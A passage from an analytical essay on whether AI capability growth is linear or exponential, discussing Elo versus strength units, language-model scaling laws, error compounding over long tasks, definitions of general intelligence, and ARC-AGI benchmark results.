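Felten argues for using Elo because chess players chose it before the debate about AI began. The United States Chess Federation divides its members into classes (master, expert, A, B, C and so on) spaced 200 points apart. He asks why anyone should switch to another metric when thinking about machines.

The history supports Felten less than it seems to. Zermelo's strengths preceded Elo's ratings by three decades. The 200-point classes also came before Elo, who writes that they were "already steeped in tradition" when he arrived and that he kept them because players accepted them. Ken Regan's course notes, *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (University at Buffalo, 2024), trace the classes to a rougher system that Kenneth Harkness devised in 1950. In the 1960s the World Chess Federation received a proposal for ratings on a direct ratio scale.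 Elo objected that the numbers were cumbersome, that averages were awkward to calculate, and that it was hard to stop ratings from drifting downwards over the years. These are sensible practical concerns for a federation that has to publish a list, but they have no bearing on how fast machines are improving.

Elo's own book contains a better argument for his unit. He set the width of a class equal to one standard deviation of a player's performances, which is roughly how much someone's play varies from game to game. Within a class, the weakest player on a good day plays about as well as the strongest on a bad day. A class is therefore a step large enough to notice, and the Hungarian writer László Mérő proposed using such steps to compare skill in any human activity. But the size of the step depends on how consistent the players are. If every player became more consistent, the same differences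 in average quality would span more classes.

In a comment on Felten's post, Sami Liedes objected to both units. He argued that intelligences can only be ranked by quality, so "any numeric measure of goodness is arbitrary" and its growth rate is no evidence of a general trend. Felten replied that this was "arguably correct for chess" but that many other AI tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images a system gets wrong.

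Liedes overstates his case, because an order alone could not predict that a player will take 64% of the points. But Felten's answer concedes a great deal, given that chess was his main example from AI, and error rates have the same problem. Take an image classifier whose error rate halves every year:

| Year | Error rate | Images classified correctly | Images per error | Halvings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
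| 0 | 16% | 84% | 6.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 8% | 92% | 12.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4% | 96% | 25 | 2 |
| 3 | 2% | 98% | 50 | 3 |

The share of correct answers rises by 8 points, then 4, then 2, so progress appears to be slowing. The number of images per error doubles every year, and the number of times the error rate has halved rises linearly. All three are reasonable ways to describe the same classifier. Someone sorting holiday photographs may care about the share of correct answers, while an engineer designing a driverless car would care more about the number of images per error.

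In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord extends the point from single tasks to intelligence itself. People disagree about what intelligence is, which he regards as a well-known problem, but a second problem gets much less attention. Even people who agreed on a definition might have only an ordinal scale, which would rank all AI systems by intelligence but leave no agreed way to assign numbers to the ranks. Progress could then be exponential on one fairly natural scale and linear on another, or show increasing returns on one and diminishing returns on the other. Ord's example of the confusion this causes is the supposedly linear progress of chess programs. He calls strength the "more fundamental" of the two chess measures, but he does not say that progress in chess is really exponential. It is unclear to him which description is best, or whether there is a fact of the matter.

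Ord's objection is a stronger reply to the sceptics than a rival exponential graph would be. Playing strength technically meets Thorstad's challenge to supply an exponential metric, but producing one proves little, because any steadily rising measure can be exponentiated. The objection applies equally to an enthusiast who concludes from an exponential curve that intelligence itself is growing exponentially.

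### What stays the same in every unit

Some facts about progress don't depend on the unit. Any sensible change of unit keeps the order of the systems, so if one program is better than another on the Elo scale, it is also better on the scale of strengths. The dates also stay the same, so two programs separated by eight years on one scale are separated by eight years on every scale.

The compute needed to match a given system also does not depend on the unit used to measure capability. Hippke found that Stockfish 3 needed 32 times the compute to play as well as Stockfish 13. That finding requires only a judgement that two programs are equally good, and it is expressed in units of compute, which are undisputed and have a true zero. By contrast, the claim that compute explains 30% of the gain between those two programs depends on measuring the gain in Elo points, and exponentiating the ratings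 would change the percentage.

Ord looks for a property of this kind in growth itself. He calls two measures *similar* if, whenever one grows without bound, the other does too. Strength and its logarithm are similar. Suppose some capability follows the hyperbola 8/(8 − *t*) from the first section, which reaches infinity at year 8. Its logarithm to base 2 is 1 at year 4, 2 at year 6, 3 at year 7 and 4 at year 7.5. Each further increase of 1 takes half as long as the one before, so the logarithm also reaches infinity at year 8. Taking logarithms turns an exponential into a straight line, but it doesn't remove a singularity. Ord concludes that forecasters looking for this kind of explosion don't need to choose between a measure and its logarithm.

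Ord acknowledges that the remedy has limits. It fails when one measure is bounded and the other isn't. For example, a system's average time between failures can go to infinity on the same date that its reliability reaches 100%. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where Karl Schwarzschild's equations of 1916 contained an infinity that physicists later traced to the choice of coordinates. He also shows that, even when a singularity would survive a change of unit, no finite stretch of data can establish that one is coming without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Whether the growth measured so far counts as linear or exponential still depends on the scale.

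Whether the gap between two competitors closes also depends on the unit. Fogelson and colleagues model a leading developer that spends exponentially more on training each year and a follower whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the follower's effective compute also grows exponentially, but more slowly. On any bounded measure, such as the share of test questions answered correctly, the gap eventually closes. On an unbounded measure, it generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If a measure kept rising linearly with the logarithm of compute, as Elo ratings in Hex do before they reach the limit of perfect play, the gap would widen forever.

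These conclusions seem to contradict each other, but the same model also gives the follower's delay in years, which does not depend on the choice of unit. Suppose both start with the same effective compute, and the leader's grows ninefold a year while the follower's grows threefold. After ten years the follower has what the leader had after five, and after twenty years it has what the leader had after ten. The delay grows steadily, even if the difference between their test scores shrinks to zero. Whether the delay matters depends on what people want the systems to do. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so further progress by the leading systems is irrelevant for that purpose.

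### Reasons to prefer one unit

The most useful test of a unit is whether it has a fixed link to something people already count, such as money or hours of work. If every 100 rating points brought in the same additional revenue, Elo would be the right unit for an investor, and steady growth in ratings would mean steady growth in revenue. If every 100 points multiplied revenue by the same factor, playing strength would be the better guide. Chess results can't show which of these holds, if either does, because that depends on the market. Fogelson and colleagues call revenue a "singularly important metric" because it also determines whether developers can afford to keep increasing their compute.

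Different users of one system may need different units. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI coding agents. One must check the code every few hours and wants each stretch of work to be correct, so the benefit stops growing once the success rate reaches 100%. The other wants to hand over ever longer tasks at a tolerable error rate, so the benefit has no upper limit. In a contest where the best system takes the whole prize, only the systems' ranking matters, much as Liedes said.

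Task length is a promising unit because hours have a true zero and an employer can put a price on them, but using it doesn't settle whether to measure progress on a logarithmic scale. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a LessWrong post, proposes treating task length as something like a Bradley–Terry score, which is the exponential of an Elo rating. If that is right, the same progress could appear as an exponential rise in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete or as a linear rise in an Elo-like rating.

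A good unit should also give the same result when the test conditions change. Chess ratings don't, because they partly measure the design of the contest. The gain from Stockfish 17 to Stockfish 18 ranged from 3 to 46 points depending on the test. Exponentiating the ratings doesn't fix this, since the gain in strength still ranges from 2% to 30%.

Some people prefer whichever scale makes the data simplest. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, another LessWrong post, defends the logarithmic scale on the grounds that test scores plotted against the logarithm of compute form symmetrical curves of about the same width. On a linear scale, the curves would be lopsided and their widths would differ enormously. The post adds that the logarithmic scale corresponds to IQ, the one measure of intelligence for which most people have some intuition. In chess, Regan similarly thinks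 the Elo formula has a special mathematical status, and he expects other signs of skill to be linear in the rating. Simplicity is a good reason for choosing a graph's axes and can make extrapolation easier, but it doesn't show that each step along an axis is worth the same. The decibel scale is also convenient, yet each decibel adds more energy than the one before.

The output that matters for an intelligence explosion is AI research, and its natural measure is how quickly a system can produce a given improvement in its successor. If this research speed were proportional to some measure of capability, each equal step on the logarithmic version of that measure would double the speed. Forecasters using the two scales would write different equations but predict the same dates. When performance is measured as research speed, Felten's comparison of machine design with chess becomes a definite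 claim that experiments could test. Chess ratings, in either unit, are very weak evidence for it.

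## Do the scaling laws of language models show diminishing returns?

Language models give better evidence about returns to compute than chess programs do, because researchers can train hundreds of them by the same method and vary only their size, data and compute. Since 2020 they have summarised the results in *scaling laws*, fitted formulas that link a model's prediction error to these inputs. Almost everyone agrees that the returns diminish, but people disagree about how quickly, and about whether prediction error is the right measure.

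### Prediction error and compute

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its error, or *loss*, is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token 100% would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69. As compute grows, the loss falls roughly along the curve

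*L* = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−α).

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *E* is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. The constant *A* sets the size of the removable error, and the exponent α sets how fast that error shrinks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local empirical model rather than a theorem, because the slope can differ between ranges or types of experiment.

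Halving the removable error takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, where α is the scaling exponent. That is about a million times the compute if α is 0.05, and about a hundred times if α is 0.15. Of the two best-known studies, one seems to support the lower exponent and the other the higher.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to 1.5 billion. The loss fell as a power law in each input, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the number of parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5%. Their equations included no minimum loss above zero, though they expected the curve to flatten before the loss reached zero.

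Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They included a floor and gave model size and data separate terms. Their numbers were slightly off because their fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the data from a published graph and obtained

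*L* = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2,085/*D*^0.366,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The second term is the penalty for having a limited model and the third is the penalty for limited training.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, converted both versions of this formula into exponents for compute:

| Fit | Exponent for compute | Error it describes | Compute needed to halve that error |
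|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.050 | The whole loss | About 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.155 | Loss above the floor | About 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | Loss above the floor | About 50 times |

The last two rows look far more encouraging, but they describe a much smaller quantity. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 lies above the floor. Fifty times the compute would halve that 0.16 and bring the total down to 1.90, but no amount of compute would halve the total, because the floor makes up most of it.

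### Why the two studies disagree

The figures of "a million times" and "a hundred times" largely describe the same curve, because most of the gap between the exponents disappears when the two groups' methods are matched. Pearce and Song took the curves from the later study, restricted them to the small models that Kaplan and colleagues had used, and left out the same parameters (those that turn tokens into numbers). They then fitted a power law without a floor and got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, close to the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues had found with one of their two ways of counting compute.

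The two teams also disagreed about how developers should use more compute. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both roughly threefold. Their advice worked better. Chinchilla, which they trained this way, outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size that had used about the same compute.

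Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used more than 900 training runs to explain this disagreement. They first reproduced the older result, in which the best model size grew with compute to the power of about 0.85. Counting the compute used by the network's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, an initial phase of smaller updates that had been too long for small models, lowered it to 0.60. Tuning the training settings separately for each model size then brought it to about 0.5, as in the later study. The schedule for slowing learning towards the end of a run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed for the disagreement, had little effect.

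Some of what looked like a general law in 2020 came from training small models badly. The later exponents are more reliable, but they too describe particular models and training methods.

### The case that these are poor returns

Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, that the scaling laws show "poor but predictable scaling". In the graph from Kaplan and colleagues, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times the compute. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. The compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists usually regard a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow as a power of its size, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3.

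Ord also points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Each was clearly better, but in most fields people would expect a clear improvement from 70 times the resources. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that halving the error again would take another million-fold increase in compute, and that the halving after that is probably out of reach.

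Ord considers the Chinchilla results even worse, because their curve bends away from a power law as compute grows. But a floor on the error, below which no model can go, would produce that bend. Porian and colleagues saw a similar bend in their data and found it fairly consistent with a power law that levels off. The error that a model could still remove is therefore not necessarily getting harder to reduce.

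Ord's figures support the claim that returns are sublinear in compute, but not the stronger claim that they are logarithmic, which the argument against an explosion depends on. If compute grows fivefold a year, accuracy by his definition grows by about 8% a year, which is slow but still exponential, doubling every eight or nine years. The choice of unit matters here, as it does in chess. The reciprocal of the error above the floor would grow by 28% to 33% a year on the later exponents, while progress measured by the loss itself would slow and eventually stop at the floor.

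Thorstad discusses scaling laws only in a footnote. He notes that a power law falls short of hyperbolic growth, and that the leading versions don't make performance proportional to inputs, as the philosopher David Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion requires. He adds that a shortage of one input can limit the gains from the others. Under the corrected formula, almost half of Chinchilla's removable error would have remained if its developers had made the model infinitely large but kept the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Such shortages are a stronger objection to an explosion than the small exponent, because a system that improves itself would need more of every scarce input, or a way to do without it.

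Ord does not conclude that scaling was a mistake. Developers had a lot of room to increase their spending, and financial returns may rise much faster than technical measures of quality. He also thinks someone may find a method with a better scaling exponent, since people learn from far less text than language models do.

### Does longer reasoning bring better returns?

Developers can also use more compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model that did this. OpenAI published charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for school students. Accuracy rose in nearly straight lines as the compute for either training or answering increased, but the compute axes were logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. *Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart*, another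 of Ord's essays, warns that such charts can be highly misleading, according to a summary in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*.

These returns are logarithmic, as the sceptics' argument requires, but they are measured by the share of contest problems solved. That share cannot exceed 100%, and how it rises depends on the contest's mix of easy and hard problems.

Reinforcement learning trains models such as o1 to reason. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), Ord argues that this training scales "surprisingly poorly". He thinks most of its benefit comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning, and that the improvement for answers of a fixed length is too small to drive progress. If he is right, more of the cost of better performance will recur each time someone uses the model. He therefore expects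 slower progress.

Epoch AI's capability index has risen steadily and doesn't show that slowdown. The best models' scores are rising faster than those of models without reasoning training, but the index doesn't separate the effects of better training and longer answers. Ord could therefore be right about the source of the gains even if they last longer than he expects.

### How small errors compound

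A small change in loss can have large consequences over a long text. In the Chinchilla example, lowering the loss from 1.97 to 1.90 raises the typical probability of the right token only from 14% to 15%. These gains multiply, so the model gives a passage of 1,000 tokens a probability about 10^34 times higher. That ratio may not matter in itself, but many useful tasks require a long series of correct steps.

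Suppose a model completes each step with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. It then completes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. The number of steps it can complete with probability one half is

*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

| Success per step | Gain in percentage points | Steps completed with probability one half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 7 |
| 99% | 9 | 69 |
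| 99.9% | 0.9 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 6,931 |

From each row to the next, the gain in accuracy shrinks by a factor of ten, while the length of the task grows tenfold. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short questions can give a false impression of slowing progress. They regard task length as closer to economic value, since employers often pay people for their time.

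For small error rates, the task length *H* is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the errors only doubles the length. If errors per step fell as slowly as the removable loss does, a fivefold annual increase in compute would lengthen tasks by only about 30% a year. The research organisation METR found that the length of software tasks AI systems could complete was doubling every seven months, which is more than a threefold increase each year. Compounding alone cannot explain this growth, so either errors on the steps that mattered fell much faster than the scaling laws for text would suggest, or the systems became better at recovering from them.

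### Sinha and colleagues' experiments

To test how long models can keep performing a task, Sinha and colleagues designed one that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers ran 100 samples on Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told the models to answer without reasoning first.

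All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but the accuracy of even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models lasted substantially longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not appear to diminish. The researchers did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes from any one family.

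Accuracy fell over successive turns, which contradicts the assumption of a constant *p*. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors these answers contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but past errors lowered their accuracy too. Past errors did not lower the accuracy of Qwen3 versions trained to reason.

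The researchers then gave leading models many words at once and searched for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even the largest models they tried could not get beyond about six words. With reasoning, the results were:

| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn at 80% success | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
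| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column uses the constant-error formula, so it is only a rough guide. The estimated accuracy per step of the best and worst of these models differs by less than 0.2 percentage points, although the best completed 18 times as many steps as the worst.

These results are good evidence that a test of single steps can hide large differences between models. They are weaker evidence about returns to compute, because the comparison between leading models does not control for the compute each one used. The task is also artificial, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. A simple program can add numbers without error, while real work offers many possible actions and often a chance to undo mistakes.

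### Do AI systems have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. He proposed that an agent, an AI system that acts on its own over many steps, has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate would then be

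*S* = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *t* is the length of the task in human working time and *h* is the agent's half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Under the model, the tasks an agent can do at 80% reliability are about a third as long as those it can do at 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. At 99% reliability, the tasks would be 1/69 as long as at 50%. If the half-life doubles every seven months, an agent would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after it reached 50%.

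Ord judged by eye that his curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two, and he called for a formal test. He also noticed that people did not fail at a constant rate. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% on tasks of 12 hours. A constant failure rate would have halved their success rate every hour and a half, leaving 0.4% at 12 hours.

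He has since withdrawn the hypothesis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts an analysis that used a more flexible curve, *S* = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ), where *s* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ = 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is lower. The fitted κ was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. With κ = 0.7, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 32% of the time on two-hour tasks, compared with 25% with a constant rate. But high reliability would be even harder to reach. The tasks it could complete 99% of the time would be about 1/420 as long as those it could complete half the time, compared with 1/69 with a constant rate.

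Even this may be weak evidence about what happens during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half the tasks and 100 minutes on the rest. It then succeeds on 50% of 26-minute tasks and 36% of 52-minute tasks. The failure rate per minute seems to fall with task length, but only because the successes on longer tasks come mostly from the easy kind.

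Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that the short and long versions shared. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. So even a precise measurement of a model's accuracy on single steps can overstate how far it will get on a long task.

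### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Compounding is also central to an older dispute about scaling. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters.

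In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. As accuracy per token rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the share of correct answers goes from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the sudden improvements became gradual.

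Later work suggests that scoring rules don't explain every abrupt gain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even under scoring rules that can register gradual progress. Loss can therefore follow a smooth scaling law while a model's abilities change abruptly.

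The jump matters to someone who needs a correct sum, even if the scoring rule explains it, because an answer with nine of its ten digits correct is of little use. Thorstad accepts that emergence is real but thinks it adds little to the case for an intelligence explosion unless someone can explain why a few sudden gains would lead to superintelligence. A jump on one task is also weak evidence of a jump on others, because each task has its own threshold.

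## Can benchmark performance stand for general intelligence?

The fourth premise of the sceptical argument is that performance on tasks such as chess is a fair guide to general intelligence. One objection is that these tasks are too narrow. Stockfish plays chess far better than any person but can do nothing else. Its rating reflects how well programmers have learned to write chess programs, and may be unrelated to general intelligence.

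The objection applies equally to enthusiasts. Between 2015 and 2017 DeepMind's Go programs went from beating the European champion to far outclassing every human player, and hardly anyone concluded that general intelligence had exploded. By the same reasoning, gradual improvement in chess is not evidence that an intelligence explosion won't happen.

Thorstad could reply that people who predict an intelligence explosion have to supply the evidence for it. That seems fair, but it would support only the weaker conclusion that nobody knows how fast general intelligence has grown, not that it has grown at most linearly.

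Researchers can also model an explosion without measuring general intelligence. The feedback loop only requires AI systems to speed up AI research, which a system could do even if it were bad at most other tasks. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a model in which AI systems already do research as well as people do and become cheaper to run. He notes that this avoids the "extremely thorny issues" of measuring intelligence, but only by describing a growing supply of equally able researchers, which he calls a labour explosion.

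Discussing general intelligence itself requires a definition. The two formal definitions that have most influenced AI research have quite different implications for how well a benchmark score measures intelligence.

### Performance in every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make it exact, they imagined an agent that repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. An environment is any computable rule for producing those observations and rewards. The intelligence of an agent π is then

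Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, on a scale that goes no higher than 1. *K*(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates μ, so simple environments carry the most weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

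This definition deals with the narrowness objection completely. If the shortest program for chess and an opponent were 1,000 bits long, chess would have a weight of about 10^−301, so an agent that played perfect chess and failed everywhere else would score almost zero. Legg and Hutter made the same point about Deep Blue.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires knowing what all the shorter programs do. Some of them run forever, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can identify which. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Joel Veness approximated the score in 2011 by testing simple learning agents on short random programs, but those programs are very different from the tasks people want AI systems to do.

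The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that the same agent can score close to the maximum with one language and close to the minimum with another. The definition therefore ranks agents only after someone has chosen a language, and the theory provides no way to determine which language is right.

The formula's weights add up to no more than 1, so the score cannot exceed 1. Intelligence measured on this scale therefore cannot grow linearly or exponentially forever. This limit follows from the choice of unit and would hold even if machines were improving explosively, so it is not evidence that capability gains are sublinear.

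### Efficiency at learning

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to treating skill as intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill at a particular task as far as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. AlphaZero, for example, played 44 million games against itself while learning chess. At ten minutes a game, a person playing nonstop would need more than 800 years to play that many.

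He proposed measuring the efficiency of learning instead, which is the definition that Thorstad mentions in his footnote. In outline, Chollet's formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)].

*Prior knowledge* is the relevant information a system has before it starts learning a task, and *experience* is the relevant information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution the system cannot work out from its practice examples alone. If the test repeats the practice examples, this share is zero, and even a perfect score does not count as intelligence. If two systems reach the same skill at a task that is equally difficult for both, and one needed twice as much knowledge and experience, that system is half as intelligent as the other on that task.

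Under Chollet's definition, a system can become more capable and less intelligent at the same time. A language model that solves twice as many problems as its predecessor, after training on ten times as much relevant material, might well score lower on intelligence. Charts of chess ratings and test results show only skill, without accounting for the prior knowledge and training used to acquire it.

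Chollet measures prior knowledge, experience and difficulty by the lengths of shortest programs, so his formula is no easier to compute than Legg and Hutter's. But it suggests a practical test in which researchers choose tasks that require little prior knowledge, give every system the same few examples, and keep the test problems secret.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published such a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his paper. Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind.

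ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a benchmark made up of games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes how it works. The system being tested is shown a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. It isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people new to the game, and it gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

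| Version | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% (contest winner, 2020) | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24% (contest winner, 2025) | 91.25% (contest winner, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026), standard setup | 0.5% (best model, March 2026) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026), developer's setup | – | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026) |

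The December 2026 figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The ARC Prize foundation runs the tests and an annual contest, whose entries must work offline on modest hardware.

The last two rows differ because of the software around the model. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company then tripled the model's score by letting it keep its reasoning between moves and compress long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a larger effect for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored between 17.5% and 62.7% under the standard setup, depending on how much it reasoned, and at least 96.7% under OpenAI's setup. So even a test designed around a formal definition doesn't give each model a single score.

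GPT-6 Astra also needed 52% fewer actions per level, on average, than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize originally used a stricter baseline, the second-best human player, but found that luck could make it unfair.

Within the game, this makes GPT-6 Astra a more efficient learner than a person. But Chollet's formula also counts the relevant knowledge a system brings to the game, and nobody knows how much of that a leading model has gained from its training data. The contest's organisers argued in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that what leading AI systems could work out still depended on what their training had covered. The tests control for prior knowledge by using puzzles that need very little of it, but developers can still train on thousands of similar puzzles.

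A small model with specialised training can score well on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that one contest entry, with only 76 million parameters and trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard. A year earlier, according to ARC Prize, the best commercial model it had verified was Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6%. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, but the small model seems very unlikely to have anything like the large one's general intelligence, so the narrowness objection applies to ARC-AGI too.

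Other entries relied on a general model that learns while it plays. The system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. In the games, it tried short series of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs to files. No one trained it on the test games. This approach is closer to what Chollet meant by acquiring a skill, although Frieder credits the result to many separate design and training choices.

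These scores are also a poor guide to the speed of progress. Test designers look for tasks that current systems fail, so a new version starts near zero, and its scores can only rise or stay there. The jump from 0.5% to 81% in about nine months reflects what models can now do, but it does not mean that general intelligence grew 160-fold. ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It plans to release a fourth version in early 2027 to test the ability to invent new ideas.

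### Do all benchmarks measure the same thing?

Perhaps no single test has to be general if scores on many tests are correlated. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he attributed this to a general factor, *g*. Among people, *g* usually accounts for a little under half of the variation in scores on a set of mental tests.

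Researchers have used factor analysis or principal component analysis to look for a similar factor in language models. Both methods reduce a large table of scores to a few underlying quantities. The first principal component is the weighted combination of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

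The first component is very large. David Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found a single factor that explained 85% of the variation. Many of those models were variants of the same few originals, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) found that the first component explained about 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%.

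Researchers agree less about what comes after the first factor. In Ruan and colleagues' analysis, the second component mainly reflected mathematics and programming. In a 2025 analysis, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI called the second component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Those models were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, a pattern that seems to reflect one company's priorities more than a basic dimension of the mind. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than a single ability, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

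A large common factor need not be intelligence. Imagine ten tests of ten entirely separate skills. Whenever a developer spends more on training, the model improves at all ten, so the scores on any two tests have a correlation of 0.8. The first component then explains

(1 + 9 × 0.8) / 10 = 82%

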